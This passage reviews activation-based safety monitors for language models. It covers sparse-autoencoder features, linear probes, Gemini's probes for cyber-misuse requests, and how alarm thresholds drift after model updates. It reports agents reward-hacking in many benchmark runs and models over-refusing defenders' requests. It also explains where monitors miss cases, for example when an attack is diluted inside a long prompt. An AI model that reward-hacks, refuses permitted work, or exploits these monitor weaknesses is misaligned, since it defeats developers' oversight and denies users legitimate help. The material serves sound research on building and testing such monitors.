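A monitor could avoid the competition by reading the feature's score before the SAE selects the top $k$. The feature would then work as a linear probe, because its score has the same form. This would not help with absorption, where the encoder has learned to give the general feature a low score. Changing the SAE's sparsity doesn't solve both problems, because Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, while Huang and colleagues found more fragile features in less sparse ones.

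### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder directions and the two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller dictionary in the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine SAEs.

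At least one of the unshared features was meaningful. It responded to formal and legal language, such as disclaimers and court documents, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An operator who wanted an alarm for legal text could have found a suitable feature in an SAE trained with one seed but not in an SAE trained with another.

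Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less worrying results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The model and dictionary were smaller than in the Llama experiment and the matching rule was looser, which probably explains much of the difference. Features that almost never reappeared were active less often, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing these unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

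The unstable features also lay in roughly the same region of activation space from one run to the next. Two SAEs can capture the same information while only one has a feature for the property an operator wants. Similarly, a map can describe positions by how far north and east they are, or by how far northeast and northwest, but only the first system has a number for "north".

A feature's dependence on the training seed doesn't make its readings inaccurate, but it does mean that finding a feature with a plausible name is weak evidence that the model itself uses that unit. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the known true features in synthetic data. An operator who retrains an SAE also has to find the feature again and repeat its tests. A safety alarm may need a rare feature that hardly affects the model's average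 prediction, so the finding that unstable features matter little to that average is not very reassuring.

### Probes that learn something else

Training rewards a probe only for separating two sets of examples, so the probe can rely on any difference between them. Smith and colleagues wanted to train a probe for harmful intent, using harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They noticed that the harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. A probe could have scored well by treating a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless, and it would then have missed harmful requests phrased as questions.

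Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. An SAE feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. The usual test on held-out examples doesn't reveal such a shortcut, because those examples come from the same source and have the same flaw.

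Both teams noticed these problems by looking at SAE features that differed between the two groups, which is one of the better-supported uses for SAEs. Ordinary probes can also reveal such problems. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation.

Wrong labels cause a different error, because training rewards a probe for reproducing them. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences whose labels seemed wrong, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than an ordinary probe, though the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences.

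### SAE features against ordinary probes

Proponents of SAEs had good reason to expect probes on SAE features to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs. A probe that reads only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that can spread its weights over thousands of activation values. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea by adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner could choose from. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two picks on test data.

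With plenty of balanced data, the selection process chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than ordinary probes when some training labels were wrong. On eight datasets with a deliberate shift, such as a change of language, ordinary logistic regression often generalised better. SAE probes did better when they could read every token in a prompt instead of just the last, winning on 19.6% of the datasets tested, but this fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also choose which tokens to use.

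Smith and colleagues got a similar result on harmful intent, the property most relevant to a runtime alarm. They trained probes on one set of requests and tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar wrappers around the text. The tests included harmless prompts with harmful wording, such as a request to repeat a dangerous sentence in capitals. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, and the best single SAE feature did much worse. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data but lost accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

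Some of the loss came from reconstruction error. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The information the SAE discarded therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. After these and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

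Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't show much about the quality of SAEs. Even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few features might not generalise better than an ordinary one, because that depends on whether the property is a simple combination of the model's concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whichever explanation is right. Nanda's point is more useful to an operator choosing a sensor. Under Marks's objection, SAE features that a person has selected or rejected by hand could still work, and these tests mostly did not cover them.

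### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The near-perfect score on harmful intent came from fairly short prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that inputs to a commercial system are much harder to classify. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many legitimate requests look similar, such as a question about how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but the tests included prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

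The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If the 20 tokens of an attack in a 900,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score zero, the average is about 0.0001, so the probe is likely to miss the attack. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token before averaging, but in a very long prompt the harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack.

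The architecture that the team selected for further tests combines these ideas. A small neural network gives each token a score $v_j$ and a positive weight $\alpha_j$. The probe computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the largest:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{reading} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

A short harmful passage can therefore raise the reading however long the prompt is. The team also tried about 2,500 architectures using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The best architectures also took a maximum over tokens and performed about as well as the selected probe.

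| Classifier | False alarms: long ordinary prompts | False alarms: harmless security conversations | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
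| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The results from the two attention probes show that the activations for long prompts contained the information needed to detect attacks. Training on such prompts cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to about 1%, but took 22 times the resources. The selected probe missed nearly as few without training on any long prompts. Multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages, remained difficult to detect even though the probes had been trained on them. All these figures use thresholds that the team fixed beforehand, so a high miss rate could mean either that a probe ranks the cases badly or only that its scores have shifted.

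Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into one figure, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the selected probe 2.64%. The researchers write that a variant of this probe beat all the language models, but in their own results the variant scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. The uncertainty is large enough that the order could change, but the probe is over 10,000 times cheaper to run.

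Combining the probe and the language model in a cascade gave the best results. The cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining cases to the language model. With about 8% of cases going to Flash, the estimated error was lower than for either classifier alone. Drawing on these findings, Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into production.

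### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

The Gemini probes classify what a user asks for, but monitoring an agent requires detecting what the model itself is doing. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking are meant to do this. The company tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the task was to work one out.

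Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning misses. If confirmed, this is important evidence for the accuracy premise, because the direction the probes use came from simple synthetic code, while the tests used capable agents on long tasks. Goodfire has a commercial interest in monitoring, so replication by a group without one would be especially valuable.

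The high rate of hacking makes the probes harder to evaluate. If 96% of runs contain a hack, an alarm that always fires is right 96% of the time, and only 40 runs in 1,000 are available for measuring false alarms. In deployment, a much larger share of runs would presumably be honest. The internet passages that activate the direction most include the one about computer makers and speed tests, and an article about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. These passages suggest that the direction represents the right concept, but they only describe gaming a metric, so the direction might also activate when an honest agent discusses cheating or fixes a test that others have exploited.

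### Uses that the evidence supports

How accurate a reading has to be depends on how common the property is and what happens after an alarm. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a cyberattack, and the selected Gemini probe misses 8.6% of these requests and wrongly flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, as it did when tested on short prompts. In a million prompts, it would catch about 91 of the 100 attack requests and flag about 7,000 harmless ones, so about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. If each alarm blocked an answer, the system would refuse 77 harmless requests for every attack request it stopped. A language model could instead check each flagged prompt, and it would read about 7,100 prompts rather than a million.

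An ordinary probe is therefore accurate enough to select cases for a more resource-intensive check, if its developers have looked for shortcuts in the training data and tested it on inputs like those it will receive. It could also block without a second check where violations are common or a mistaken refusal does little harm. Goodfire suggests using its probes to find broken training environments that encourage reward hacking. This requires even less accuracy, because developers can average the readings over many runs before changing anything.

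A single SAE feature is better suited to exploring data and suggesting what to build a probe for. A high reading can be a good reason to look more closely. A zero reading is much weaker evidence, because a more specific feature may have activated instead, or a change of wording may have pushed the activation below the cutoff. A controller that stopped steering whenever the feature read zero would sometimes stop while the property was still present.

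## Whether an alarm threshold keeps its error rates

A controller that gates or blocks only checks whether a reading is above the threshold. Its behaviour therefore depends on the operating point, and the stability premise holds only if that point stays the same when the inputs change or developers update the model. A good AUROC is no evidence that it will stay the same, as the example of the alarm whose scores all rose by 2 shows.

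### A small shift in the scores

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags every harmless prompt whose old score was above 1.03, about 15% of them.

Suppose also that harmful prompts score 3 on average, with the same spread. The update raises the share of harmful prompts that the alarm catches from 75% to 98%. If the update had lowered every score by 1.3 instead, the alarm would flag only one harmless prompt in 7,000 but catch just 27% of the harmful ones. The AUROC is 0.983 before the update and after either shift.

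A shift changes the false positive rate proportionally more at a strict threshold than at a loose one. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, the same increase of 1.3 raises false positives to about 36%, a sevenfold increase compared with fifteenfold at the stricter threshold.

### Many readings and few real cases

A controller that takes a reading at every token needs a very strict threshold. If each of $n$ independent readings has a probability $p$ of a false trigger, the probability of at least one is

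$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the rate used earlier, 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of at least one false trigger. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the formula to agents that make several attempts at a task, where a 5% rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten attempts. If the errors aren't assumed to be independent, the probability can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$, or from 0.1% to 100% for the 1,000-token answer. Developers can't work out the rate for whole answers from the rate for single tokens, so they have to measure it directly.

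If the readings at each token were independent, limiting false triggers to 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers would require a false-trigger rate of about one token in 100,000. For normally distributed scores, that puts the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean score then rose by half a standard deviation, the system would interrupt 8% of harmless answers instead of 1%.

The problem is worse when real cases are rare, as they were for the Gemini probes. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and an alarm catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. If a shift then raises the false positive rate to 15%, reviewers who expected about 10,000 alarms per million prompts get about 150,000, and fewer than one in a thousand is correct.

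Thresholds can miss their target error rates even when the model hasn't changed. Gao set thresholds for activation monitors on one group of cases and tested them on another. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text with planted instructions. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. The AUROC was for single attempts, while the threshold applied to groups of ten, which probably explains part of the gap.

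Gao also calculates how many independent harmless cases a developer needs before any threshold can guarantee a given false-positive rate with 95% confidence. The minimum is 59 cases for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 such cases, so Gao set no threshold. The monitors were still useful in a test of detecting high-stakes conversations, where adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms.

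### When developers update the model

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether a threshold still holds after the model is updated. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts in open models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's next public version. They tested 16 updates and repeated two on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. They averaged each result over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, because a 1% threshold depends on only the few highest-scoring prompts.

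Shire and Kim define a threshold as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and failing open if the rate falls by at least half. In 18 tests, the threshold failed closed ten times, failed open once, and stayed between these limits seven times. The table shows six of the tests.

| Update | False positives, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
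| Gemma 2 9B to its chat version | 6.8 times | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B to its first instruction-trained version | 5.9 times | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B chat to Qwen2.5 7B chat | 1.03 times | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B chat v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

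In the Mistral test in the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. (The 17.4 is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it is the average of each split's ratio.) The alarm also caught twice as many harmful prompts, so a developer who tested it only on those would have thought it had improved. In the last row, the alarm flagged far fewer harmless prompts but caught only half as many harmful ones. AUROC fell slightly in both tests, so the developer could not have used it to tell which failure had occurred.

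The extra false positives affect some users more than others. Shire and Kim also used 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After the first Mistral update, one middle-layer probe flagged 48.0% of them, up from 5.3%.

Eight of the ten thresholds that failed closed were in the first batch of nine tests, which all started from base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). In the second batch, where nearly all the updates started from instruction-trained models, two failed closed and one failed open. The kind of update may not explain the difference, because the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two batches. When they took the second batch's readings at the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, none failed closed and two more failed open. So a developer can't assume an update will move a threshold in a particular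 direction.

In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. At the worst-affected layer, the false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after 25 training steps on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the region that the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only one model per condition, so the exact ratio may not hold up, but safety training could clearly disrupt the alarm. The errors were largest after 25 steps, the shortest run they tried, so keeping an update short does not necessarily prevent this disruption.

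### Two numbers that explain most of the drift

The updates mostly left the information that the probes need intact. When Shire and Kim fitted new probes to the updated models, AUROC changed by a median of only 0.002. What changed was mainly the average and spread of the scores. They tested this explanation with a two-moment model, which predicts each harmless prompt's new score from its old score $s$:

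$$\tilde s = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the same quantities after it. Suppose the mean rises from 0 to 0.8 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. Every prompt that used to score above 1.17 now scores above the threshold of 2.33, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 12%. The change in the mean alone would raise the rate only to 6%.

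Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second batch before they had any of its scores. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57, and a model using only the mean did so in 46. Many of these rates had barely moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was close in 17 and the mean alone in nine. The two-moment model can explain a change only after it has happened, because it needs scores from the updated model.

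### Checking and resetting the threshold

After an update, developers may check only a probe's AUROC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 and a failure as a final AUROC below 0.70. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, caused large drops in 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. None of Shire and Kim's 18 probes had a large drop or a failure by these definitions.

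Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold $T$, runs them through the updated model, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The function $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The check gives a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the previous example, $G$ is 12.

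They compared this check with the AUROC criteria on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first batch. In an average split, the false-positive rate had doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The AUROC criteria flagged two of these, while the new check flagged about 95 and gave false warnings for about five of the other 53. A standard statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores flagged slightly more of the 103, but also nearly half of the other 53. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the new check.

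The developer can also use the same prompts to reset the threshold, by scoring 1,000 of them with the updated model and picking a new threshold that flags 1%. In all nine tests of the first batch, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. A single reset is less precise, and with 1,000 independent prompts the true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

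This repair works only if the reference prompts are harmless and come from the same kind of traffic as the prompts used to set the original threshold. About ten of the 1,000 prompts determine the new threshold, so a few unsuitable ones could distort it. The developer therefore needs a trusted set that unauthorised people can't change.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the reset alarm caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. AUROC can understate such a loss. In Duan's results, harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUROC, but at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

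Duan's repair maps the new model's activations back towards the old model's, and it fixed all 111 probes that needed it, as measured by AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair on their two batches and their fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test with one version, and in three to six of every nine tests with the other. A developer who uses this repair still has to measure the operating point afterwards.

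### When the inputs change

New inputs can change the threshold's error rates even if the model stays the same. The developer can't detect this by rescoring stored prompts, because their scores haven't changed. They need recent prompts, preferably with labels.

Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for labelled examples when resetting the threshold after an update. Shire and Kim tested a method that resets the threshold so that the same share of all traffic exceeds it as before. This works if the proportion of harmful prompts stays the same. But when that proportion rose from 1% to 5%, the method raised the threshold too far, and the alarm caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

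How much a new threshold helps depends on how the scores have changed. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared two kinds of change using artificial scores. Adding the same amount to every score left AUROC unchanged but reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to guessing. When the added amount was large, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC, and a new threshold then recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss, so a developer facing this kind of change needs a better probe.

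Real inputs seem to cause both problems. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a harmfulness score based on a model's attention patterns. On an unfamiliar set of prompts, AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. At the original threshold, the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. A better threshold raised it only to 0.664. But when they translated the original prompts into another language and back into English, the original threshold worked as well as before, so rewording does not always cause a problem.

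Detectors that read text rather than activations can have this weakness too. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested text detectors that look for planted instructions, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. They missed between 1% and 97% of the instructions, depending on the detector and the type of input.

### What a false trigger costs

The damage from a drifting threshold also depends on what each false trigger does. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied speech models that can listen while they talk but often miss the first words when a user interrupts. The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the models' average activations while listening and while speaking, and added it when an interruption began. With one model, PersonaPlex, this raised the share of correct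 answers to interrupting questions from 28% to 45%, close to the 49% the model achieved without an interruption.

They also added the vector at random wrong moments while a model was answering, and had a language model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Quality fell gradually as the false triggers became more frequent. The experiment tests the effect of mistimed steering, but it does not test an activation reading as the sensor, because in normal use a sound-level detector triggers the steering.

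The decline is probably gradual largely because the intervention is brief. The steering fades out over three of the model's time steps, about a quarter of a second. Longer steering gave worse results even when it started at the right moment. By contrast, one false trigger from a block ends the answer, and one wrong reading in CAST steers all the text that follows. A 63% chance of at least one false trigger per answer would make a block unusable, but it might be acceptable for a push this brief. A developer who expects a threshold to drift therefore has good reason to choose a short, weak intervention, and to have a fallback for the period between a model update and the next measurement of the error rates.

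## Whether the reading contains enough to choose an action

Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question about which laboratory chemicals release a toxic gas when mixed. The operator has authorised one of them, a safety officer, to ask such questions, but not the other. A "dangerous chemistry" feature activates equally on both requests, and both readings are correct, so the accuracy premise holds. But the operator wants the chatbot to answer the officer and refuse the other person, and a controller that receives only this feature has to treat them alike, so the sufficiency premise fails.

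If two requests match word for word and the model has no other context, its activations match too, so no probe or SAE could tell them apart. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes this limit for probes, which respond to a request's text without independent evidence of intent or authorisation. Its example is a malicious program that one person analyses during an authorised investigation and another adapts for an attack. The two requests can share technical vocabulary but need opposite decisions. The investigator could mention their job, but anyone can type the same claim.

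Even when the text mentions authorisation, a system may use the information badly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined how language models respond to people who defend computer systems. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation (for example, by saying that the user was on the defending team in an exercise) and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Mentioning authorisation apparently made these models more likely to refuse. Fixing that requires a better decision rule, whereas a controller that never receives the claim needs a different input.

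### Four risks and three gaps

*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) separates these two problems. In each situation, the controller must assist, ask for clarification or refuse. Each response has a loss between 0 and 1 in each situation, and the controller's risk is its average loss over all situations. A reading $Z$ is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller using only $Z$ has the same risk as the best controller with full information (the situation, the governing policy and the recorded evidence).

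They compare four risks. $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest risk with full information, and $R_Z^*$ is the lowest risk for any rule that uses only the reading. Designers usually limit themselves to one family of rules, such as weighted sums, and $R_D$ is the lowest risk within that family. $R_{\text{fit}}$ is the risk of the rule they actually end up with after training. The total excess loss is then the sum of three gaps:

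$$R_{\text{fit}} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_Z^* - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{(R_D - R_Z^*)}_{\text{accessibility gap}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{fit}} - R_D)}_{\text{fitting gap}}$$

A designer can reduce the fitting gap with more data or better training, and the accessibility gap with a more flexible family of rules. To reduce the information gap, the designer must change what the controller receives.

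In one test on the open model Qwen2.5, the controller received 16 SAE features, each only as on or off. The four risks were 0.338, 0.398, 0.444 and 0.466, which gives an information gap of 0.060, an accessibility gap of about 0.047 and a fitting gap of 0.022. When Li and Shen let the rule use combinations of two features, the accessibility gap fell to 0.007. In a separate experiment, they increased the training situations from 16 to 144, and the average fitting gap fell from 0.130 to zero. Neither change could affect the information gap.

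*On Experiments* (2025) proves that processing an observation can never lower the best achievable risk, because anyone with the original could do the same processing first. An SAE control signal typically goes through several processing steps: the SAE encodes the activation, the designer keeps a few features, and a threshold reduces each one to on or off. Each step can discard information needed to choose an action, and later steps cannot recover it without another source.

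### Two requests with the same code

Li and Shen give an example from SmolLM2, a small open model. The controller received two on/off features, so it could distinguish only four codes. One policy covered messages about disability accommodations. It allowed help with accessible scheduling and referrals but forbade fabricating medical documents. Under this policy, one person wanted a respectful acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office, while another wanted a fake letter from a clinician. Both requests produced the code 00, so the controller could not tell them apart.

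| Request | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the controller assists with the first request and refuses the second, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100)/2 = 0.050. If both requests share one code, the controller has to take the same action for both. The best choice is then refusal, with an average loss of 0.3125, so the person with the legitimate request gets no help. The information gap is the difference between the two losses, 0.2625.

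Li and Shen picked this pair after seeing the data, so it illustrates a collision but doesn't show how much loss a typical one causes. The result also depends on how common each request is. If nine in ten requests were legitimate, the best shared choice would be to assist. The average loss would then be 0.08, only 0.07 more than with full information, but the system would write every fake letter requested.

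A reader can tell these two requests apart, unlike the two identical chemistry questions. The distinction is in the text but missing from the two-feature code. The audit cannot show where the distinction was lost, because it compares only the full situation with the final code.

### Conflicts that comparisons of pairs miss

A developer might test a reading by taking every pair of situations with the same code and checking that some response suits both. Li and Shen constructed a case in which this test finds no problem:

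| Situation | Ask for clarification | Refuse | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asking works in situations 1 and 2, assisting in 1 and 3, and refusing in 2 and 3. Each response has a loss of 1 in the remaining situation. If the controller chooses among the three responses with equal probability, the expected loss is 1/3 in every situation, and no other mixture has a lower worst-case expected loss.

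They prove that with $m$ possible responses, the smallest conflicting groups never contain more than $m$ situations. With three responses, checking all pairs and triples is therefore enough. For a steering controller that chooses among ten strengths, a conflict could involve ten situations even if every smaller group is compatible. Developers can avoid this search by calculating the information gap directly from the average loss of each response within each code and the lowest loss in each situation.

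It isn't known how often such three-way conflicts occur in practice. In Qwen2.5, three situations built to have this pattern of losses shared a two-feature code, so real features can merge such a group. A search through ordinary language requests found a candidate, but the conflict disappeared in independent data and again in a new test with new paraphrases, new responses and three versions of the judge's instructions.

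### Audits of three models

To measure information gaps, Li and Shen wrote 240 situations in 20 policy areas, such as changes to payroll details and the release of medical records. They later added 96 more in eight new areas. Each model answered every situation in all three ways, which let Li and Shen calculate the best choice for any code. For the main tests, they used the two SAE features that individually reduced the loss most on a separate set of situations. SmolLM2 and Phi each had two SAEs trained with different random seeds.

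Two people rated 528 of SmolLM2's responses for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. Language models scored the responses in the other tests. The table shows the information gaps when the controller received the policy text as well as the two features.

| Model and source of ratings | Situations | Information gap |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, people | 96 in new policy areas | 0.1166 and 0.1082 |
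| SmolLM2, people | 80 from the original areas | 0.0345 and 0.0353 |
| Phi, language model | 96 from the original areas | 0.0557 and 0.0491 |
| Phi, language model | 96 in the later areas | 0.0436 and 0.0331 |
| Qwen2.5, language model | 96 from the original areas | 0.137 |

The first row is the best evidence, because people rated the responses and none of the policy areas had influenced the choice of features. For the first SAE, the lowest possible loss was 0.186 with full information and 0.303 with the policy and two features, a gap of 0.117, or about 63%. Without the policy, the gap was 0.148, so adding the policy closed only about a fifth of it. The gaps in the second row are smaller, but some of its situations came from policy areas used to select the features.

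The loss combines several ratings, so a gap of 0.1166 does not mean that 12% more responses were unsafe. In the new areas, the gaps were 0.052 and 0.031 on the safety ratings alone, and both were about 0.20 on adherence to the policy. In these situations, a controller with too little information would err mostly by breaking the operator's rules, presumably including those about when to help.

Some of the measured gap may come from chance variation in the ratings. The full-information controller picks the lowest of three losses in every situation, and each human-rated loss comes from a single response. If one response happened to turn out unusually well, it lowers that controller's measured loss. Li and Shen's statistical intervals reflect variation between policy areas and do not correct for this.

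The automatic scores are weaker evidence. On SmolLM2's responses, they correlated with the human losses at only 0.38. The judge for Qwen2.5 also received a label showing which response the policy required. Still, the gap stayed positive for Phi when the researchers changed the judge or left out any one policy area.

### Wider readings and other responses

Two on/off features are a very narrow reading, and nobody would have to build a controller that way. Li and Shen also tested larger numbers of features. These are the gaps for the human-rated SmolLM2 responses in the new policy areas, again with the policy supplied:

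| Features | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Adding features cannot widen the information gap, because a controller can ignore the extra ones. But even when the gap is zero, the data available for fitting may not be enough to learn the best responses. In one SmolLM2 test with 64 features, each of the 96 situations had its own code, so a lookup table could assign the best response to every one. However, none of those codes appeared among the 144 situations available for fitting, so a table built from those would have had no entry for any of the 96. Adding features can therefore close the information gap but leave a rule that fails on new situations, unless the rule generalises to codes that were not in the fitting data.

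Rules that generalise seem feasible. In a Qwen2.5 experiment that used the strengths of 64 features instead of on/off values, three standard kinds of rule had excess losses of 0.035 to 0.047 on held-out situations. These losses are much smaller than the information gap of 0.156 for two on/off features without the policy, although the two tests used different layers.

Two on/off features provide four codes, which is enough to identify the best of three responses, but the selected features did not separate the situations according to which response was best. In one set of Qwen2.5 tests, the average gap was 0.128 with two features and 0.208 with no reading at all, so the features provided less than 40% of the value of full information. In one Phi test, they added nothing beyond the policy text. The SAEs for SmolLM2 reconstructed activations on these situations far worse than on ordinary web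 text, so SAEs trained on more suitable data might do better.

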